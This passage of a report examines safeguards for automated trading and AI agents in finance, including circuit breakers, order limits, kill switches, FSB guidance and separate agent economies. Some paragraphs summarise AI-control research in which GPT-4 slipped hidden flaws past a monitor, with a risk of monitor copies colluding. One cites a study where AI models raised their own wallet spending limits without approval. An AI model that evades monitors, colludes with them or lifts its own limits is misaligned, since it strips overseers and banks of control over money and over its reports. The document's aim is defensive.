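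Pilots may also perform better than people who supervise financial systems, because airlines test them regularly in simulators and few financial jobs require anything comparable. Real crews may do better than the 16 pilots in the NASA experiment, whose copilot had orders not to offer help. But a supervisor on a night shift at a bank may have no colleague to ask.

People who supervise automated trading also affect one another, unlike supervisors in cockpits and clinics. If supervisors at 20 banks see the same alarm and switch off their trading programs, they remove buyers from a falling market, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in 2010. This problem cannot appear in an experiment with one supervisor and one machine.

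These experiments also did not test the supervision of AI agents. The recruiters judged one recommendation at a time, with all the relevant information in front of them. An agent that buys supplies might take 30 steps before it asks for approval, and a mistake in the third step, such as a misread delivery date, could be hard to spot in the finished order. Few published experiments seem to have tested professionals who oversee agents that trade, buy goods or move money, so firms that rely on such supervision have little direct evidence that it works.

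## Evidence on safeguards

Nobody can check automated trades one at a time, so exchanges and firms also rely on automatic safeguards. Some of these have been tested in real crises, others have been tested only in simulation, and several proposals for AI agents have not been implemented.

### How circuit breakers work

The Brady report recommended circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and American exchanges introduced them the following year. Under the present rules, all trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

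Individual shares have had their own circuit breakers since the 2010 flash crash. Shares in a large company can now normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell below $95, which would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

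A trading halt gives potential buyers time to raise money and work out what an asset is worth. But borrowers must still meet lenders' demands for cash, so the selling may resume afterwards.

### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened about 5% lower after Chinese shares fell steeply. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide breaker, but the single-share breakers paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by the SEC's staff. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many companies' shares and trade like shares themselves. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning some of the holdings had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not value the funds reliably or protect themselves by trading the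 holdings. Many held back, and one fund of dividend-paying companies briefly fell by about 35%, far more than the shares it owned. Pausing related assets separately can therefore drive buyers away, as the pause in sterling futures may have done the following year.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. The American circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

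| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 5%, a 15-minute halt | 7%, a 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 7%, market closes for the day | 13%, another 15-minute halt |
| Days with a halt | 4 and 7 January | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March |
| After trading resumed | Prices reached the second threshold in about six minutes on the first day and two on the second | Prices never reached the second threshold |

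Trading resumed in an orderly way after each of the American halts, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had halted, and on 16 March it lost 12%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, its members had helped to design and run the system, and the Federal Reserve's huge support for markets that month may explain part of the calming effect.

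Chinese shares kept falling after regulators withdrew the circuit breaker, and they lost about a fifth of their value over January.

### The magnet effect

When China's securities regulator withdrew its circuit breaker, it said the rule had produced a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today while the index is down 4% and trading will stop at 5%. Selling at once costs the fund an extra 0.3% because buyers are scarce. Being caught in a halt would cost it 3% because it would miss a payment to its lender. The fund should therefore sell immediately if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 10%. Its sale makes a halt more likely, which may lead a second fund, whose threshold is 20%, to sell too.

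Chen, Petukhov and their co-authors reach a similar result with a theoretical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors in the model who have borrowed can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they cut them beforehand. As a result, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers a halt.

The magnet effect is hard to detect because a market that has fallen 4% often keeps falling for reasons unrelated to circuit breakers. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited each share's daily movement, and found that prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of early selling in New York on 27 October 1997, the only day before 2020 when the American market-wide breaker operated. The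 working group that studied March 2020 found no significant magnet effect.

The distance between thresholds may explain part of this disagreement. In 1997 the American thresholds were falls of roughly 4.5% and 7%, and the market reached the second less than half an hour after reopening. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, and those of 2020 were six points apart. A trader who has just been through one halt has more reason to rush to sell if the next threshold is close. However, ordinary price movements are also more likely to reach a nearby threshold, so three episodes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

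The evidence is better for pauses in single shares, because there are many more of them to study. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared Nasdaq shares with and without pauses. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. The case for a pause therefore depends on what would have happened without it. A few minutes of higher trading costs are worth accepting if the pause prevents a trade at one cent, but not if the share was about to recover anyway.

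### Limits inside the firm

A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so it can't stop a firm from ruining itself while the market as a whole is calm. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block those that would exceed a credit or capital limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

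The SEC's market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's trading program went wrong in 2012, but Knight had not connected its limits to its orders. Some controls would have worked much better than others.

| Control | Effect on Knight's faulty orders |
|---|---|
| Human approval of large orders | None, because each order was small |
| Limit on the total position, able to block orders | Would have stopped them within seconds |
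| Limit on how often a program may repeat an action | Would have stopped them almost at once |
| Kill switch (a way to halt a system immediately) | Would have worked once someone used it; five minutes' delay would have cost about $50 million |
| Release to one server at a time | Could have missed the fault, which was on the server without the new code |
| Release to a few orders at first | Would probably have exposed the fault cheaply |

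The last row assumes that Knight's system spread orders evenly over its eight servers. If Knight had sent 20 trial orders, there would have been a 93% chance that at least one reached the faulty server. A staged release would also have limited the CrowdStrike failure. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

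Since 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms to have a kill switch and a limit on how many times a program can repeat an action. A program that reaches the limit must stop until a member of staff turns it back on.

On 2 May 2022, only some of Citigroup's trading controls in London worked. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, automatic controls blocked $255 billion and let the remaining $189 billion through to a selling program. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but only the first few were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. The hard limits and the cancellation prevented a far larger loss,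 but the warnings had no effect because they depended on a person's attention.

### Fallbacks and critical suppliers

When a limit or kill switch stops an automated system, somebody still has to do its work. On 31 January 2023, a ransomware attack disabled software from ION, a company that processes derivatives trades for brokers, and dozens of firms had to record and match trades by hand. Markets stayed open, though American regulators couldn't publish their weekly figures on traders' positions for several weeks. Manual work was therefore a usable fallback at firms where staff still understood the task, which could wait overnight, but it would not have worked for a task that had to finish in seconds.

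Switching suppliers also takes time. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers a right to move between cloud providers, normally within a 30-day transition period. From January 2027, it also bans switching charges. These rules help a bank whose supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product, but they don't help during a six-hour outage unless the bank has already set up a second supplier.

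Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks and left banks to supervise their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, lets European authorities oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. Officials can inspect these companies and fine them for refusing to cooperate, but they address a supplier's weaknesses through recommendations. Britain's regime, which also began in January 2025, lets regulators set binding rules for suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any.

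Neither regime has a record that shows whether it works. Microsoft had been on the EU's first list for almost a year when its email and office software failed for about 24 hours in November 2026. One outage is weak evidence of how many others the oversight prevented, if any. Direct oversight also can't protect customers from a foreign government's order like the one that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026.

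### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has produced the most detailed international guidance on AI agents. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report of 10 June, set out 12 non-binding practices. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not write them to address the risks of the most advanced AI models, though some would help.

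Many of the practices resemble controls on trading programs. Firms should give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, and should test whether staff can persuade it to exceed its limits. An agent that handles money might need a person's approval for payments above a set amount, or have no direct access to payment systems. Kill switches can shut an agent down completely or return its work to people step by step. Firms that use outside AI for important work should be ready to switch to another supplier or do the work by hand.

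An approval threshold for single payments has the same gap as approval of large orders at Knight. If an agent needs approval only for payments above £10,000, it can make 200 payments of £9,000 and spend £1.8 million without approval. A firm can close the gap by also limiting the agent's total spending per hour or per day.

The final version of the FSB's report appeared on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of supervision should depend on how important, autonomous and explainable the system is. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret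 goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds the report's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or instructions. A bank may therefore need to retest an agent after such a change.

The consultation report gives one encouraging example of human approval, at a large bank that uses an agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. Staff approve each rule before it takes effect, so they don't have to review millions of payments. The agent contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in half a year. The bank reported no comparison group, so other measures may have caused some of that fall.

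Where even this is too slow, the FSB accepts that AI may have to do the monitoring. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents this as a response to the limits of human review at scale. Simulations give the idea some support. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and tested whether it could slip in hidden flaws. A weaker but more trusted model screened the programs and sent the most suspicious to people. This worked substantially better than simpler methods. They also tested a second copy of GPT-4 as the monitor, which required precautions against the two copies colluding.

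### Consent and market-wide limits

Customers' own agents fall outside a bank's internal controls. Infobae reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve wants banks to strictly authenticate these agents and verify the customer's consent to each action. He also called for technical limits on what agents can do. CNA reports that legitimate agents could also cause the fast bank runs he fears, so authentication alone would not prevent them.

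Requiring customers to approve each action could slow a bank run, because they take time to answer. In the earlier example, a bank with only minutes to sell its loans became unsafe once 42 people withdrew, including 20 who needed their money anyway. If a false rumour prompted the agents of all 80 other depositors to request withdrawals, but only a quarter of those depositors approved within ten minutes, only 40 people would have withdrawn by then. The bank would have a little time to deny the rumour or ask the central bank for help. However, customers who have to confirm every small purchase may stop reading the requests, as supervisors do.

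Spending limits also have to be outside the agent's control. BTC-ECHO describes a study in which most of the AI models tested could raise the limits on their own digital wallets without human approval.

*Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sarah Breeden's warning that agents trained in similar ways could react identically to a shock, and that this might call for new regulation. Her concern extends to agents that obey all their limits. For example, if 50 firms each allow their agents to sell at most £20 million of an asset in five minutes, the agents can together sell £1 billion without breaking any firm's rule. Breeden has suggested guardrails for the market as a whole. Circuit breakers already act on the whole market, but only after prices have fallen. A guardrail that acted sooner would need current information about many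 firms' positions, which competitors don't share and no regulator now receives in real time from every market.

### A separate economy for agents

A more ambitious proposal is to keep agents' dealings partly separate from the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with one another. They describe such economies by whether anyone designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily the sandbox and the human economy affect each other. They expect a vast, permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes.

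An agent economy could be made less permeable by having agents trade in their own currency, with human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money. Automated monitors would watch in real time, and people would handle the serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully sealed economy would be useless, and that no single company or government controls how permeable an agent economy becomes.

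Cryptocurrency gives a rough idea of how such a barrier might perform. Its total value fell by about two thirds between late 2021 and the end of 2022, but the wider financial system suffered little, largely because banks had little money in it. Some problems still spread in both directions. Silvergate, an American bank that served cryptocurrency firms, had to close in March 2023 after many of them withdrew their deposits. Days later USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, fell below 90 cents because part of its reserves was stuck at Silicon Valley Bank.

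Agents that buy milk or pay wages would be harder to isolate. If a supermarket's agents hold £2 million in an agent currency that loses half its value, the supermarket loses £1 million and still needs to buy milk, even if the exchange into pounds is closed.

### How far each safeguard has been tested

| Safeguard | Test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Real stress | Orderly in the US in 2020; failed in China in 2016 |
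| Single-share pauses | Real stress | Prevent absurd prices; disrupted fund prices in 2015 |
| Automatic limits on orders | Real stress | Effective when connected; partial at Citigroup |
| Kill switches for trading programs | Real stress | Depend on how quickly someone acts |
| Staged release | Real use | Limits the damage if each stage can expose the fault |
| Manual fallback | Real stress | Worked for slow tasks after the ION attack |
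| Critical-supplier regimes | In force, effect unknown | No measured reduction in outages |
| AI monitoring AI | Simulation | Promising, weaker if the models share faults or collude |
| Approval thresholds for payment agents | Proposed; some firms use them | No public record from a crisis |
| Consent to each action by a customer's agent | Only proposed | None |
| Market-wide guardrails for agents | Only proposed | None |
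| Separate agent economy | Only proposed | None |

### The case against new rules, and the costs

The FCA has said it does not plan extra regulations for AI, because existing rules already make firms and named senior managers responsible for their systems and for how they treat customers. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly. Jonathan Hall's comparison between AI agents and human ones supports the same position. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group representing large banks and other firms, agrees. It told the FSB that the FSB's practices should stay "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral", and it opposed turning the examples into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026).

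Parliament's Treasury Committee replied in January 2026 that waiting to see what happens could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. Commenting on that spring's advances in AI, Breeden said central banks should be prepared for further surprises. Her warning can support either side, since it makes detailed rules about particular models look unwise but strengthens the case for limits that work whatever the model does, such as a cap on how much money an agent can move in an hour.

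Safeguards can also fail. On 3 June 2024, faulty price limits from a shared American data system paused trading in up to 40 stocks, and one class of Berkshire Hathaway shares appeared to lose more than 99% of its value. The operators suspected a new software release and switched to a backup site that still ran the old version. The exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

False alarms add up even when the software is sound. If a bank runs 200 agents and each one's automatic stop misfires once in 1,000 days, the bank has a false halt every five days on average. If a genuine fault occurs once in 100 days among all the agents, the bank has 20 false halts for every necessary one, and staff will be tempted to loosen the limits.

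A bank has to pay for a standby supplier even when it isn't needed. If the standby costs £2 million a year and prevents an average of £1 million a year in losses to the bank, the bank will decline to pay for it, although customers may lose another £1.5 million from the same outages. This is an argument for requiring a standby by law. A standby helps only if it is independent of the first supplier, which the bank may be unable to find out.

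If an automated monitor has the same blind spots as the agent it supervises, a bank may see fewer alerts and conclude that the agent has improved. A fixed spending cap enforced by the payment system is much less sophisticated than an AI monitor, but it isn't subject to the agent's misunderstandings, and the agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.
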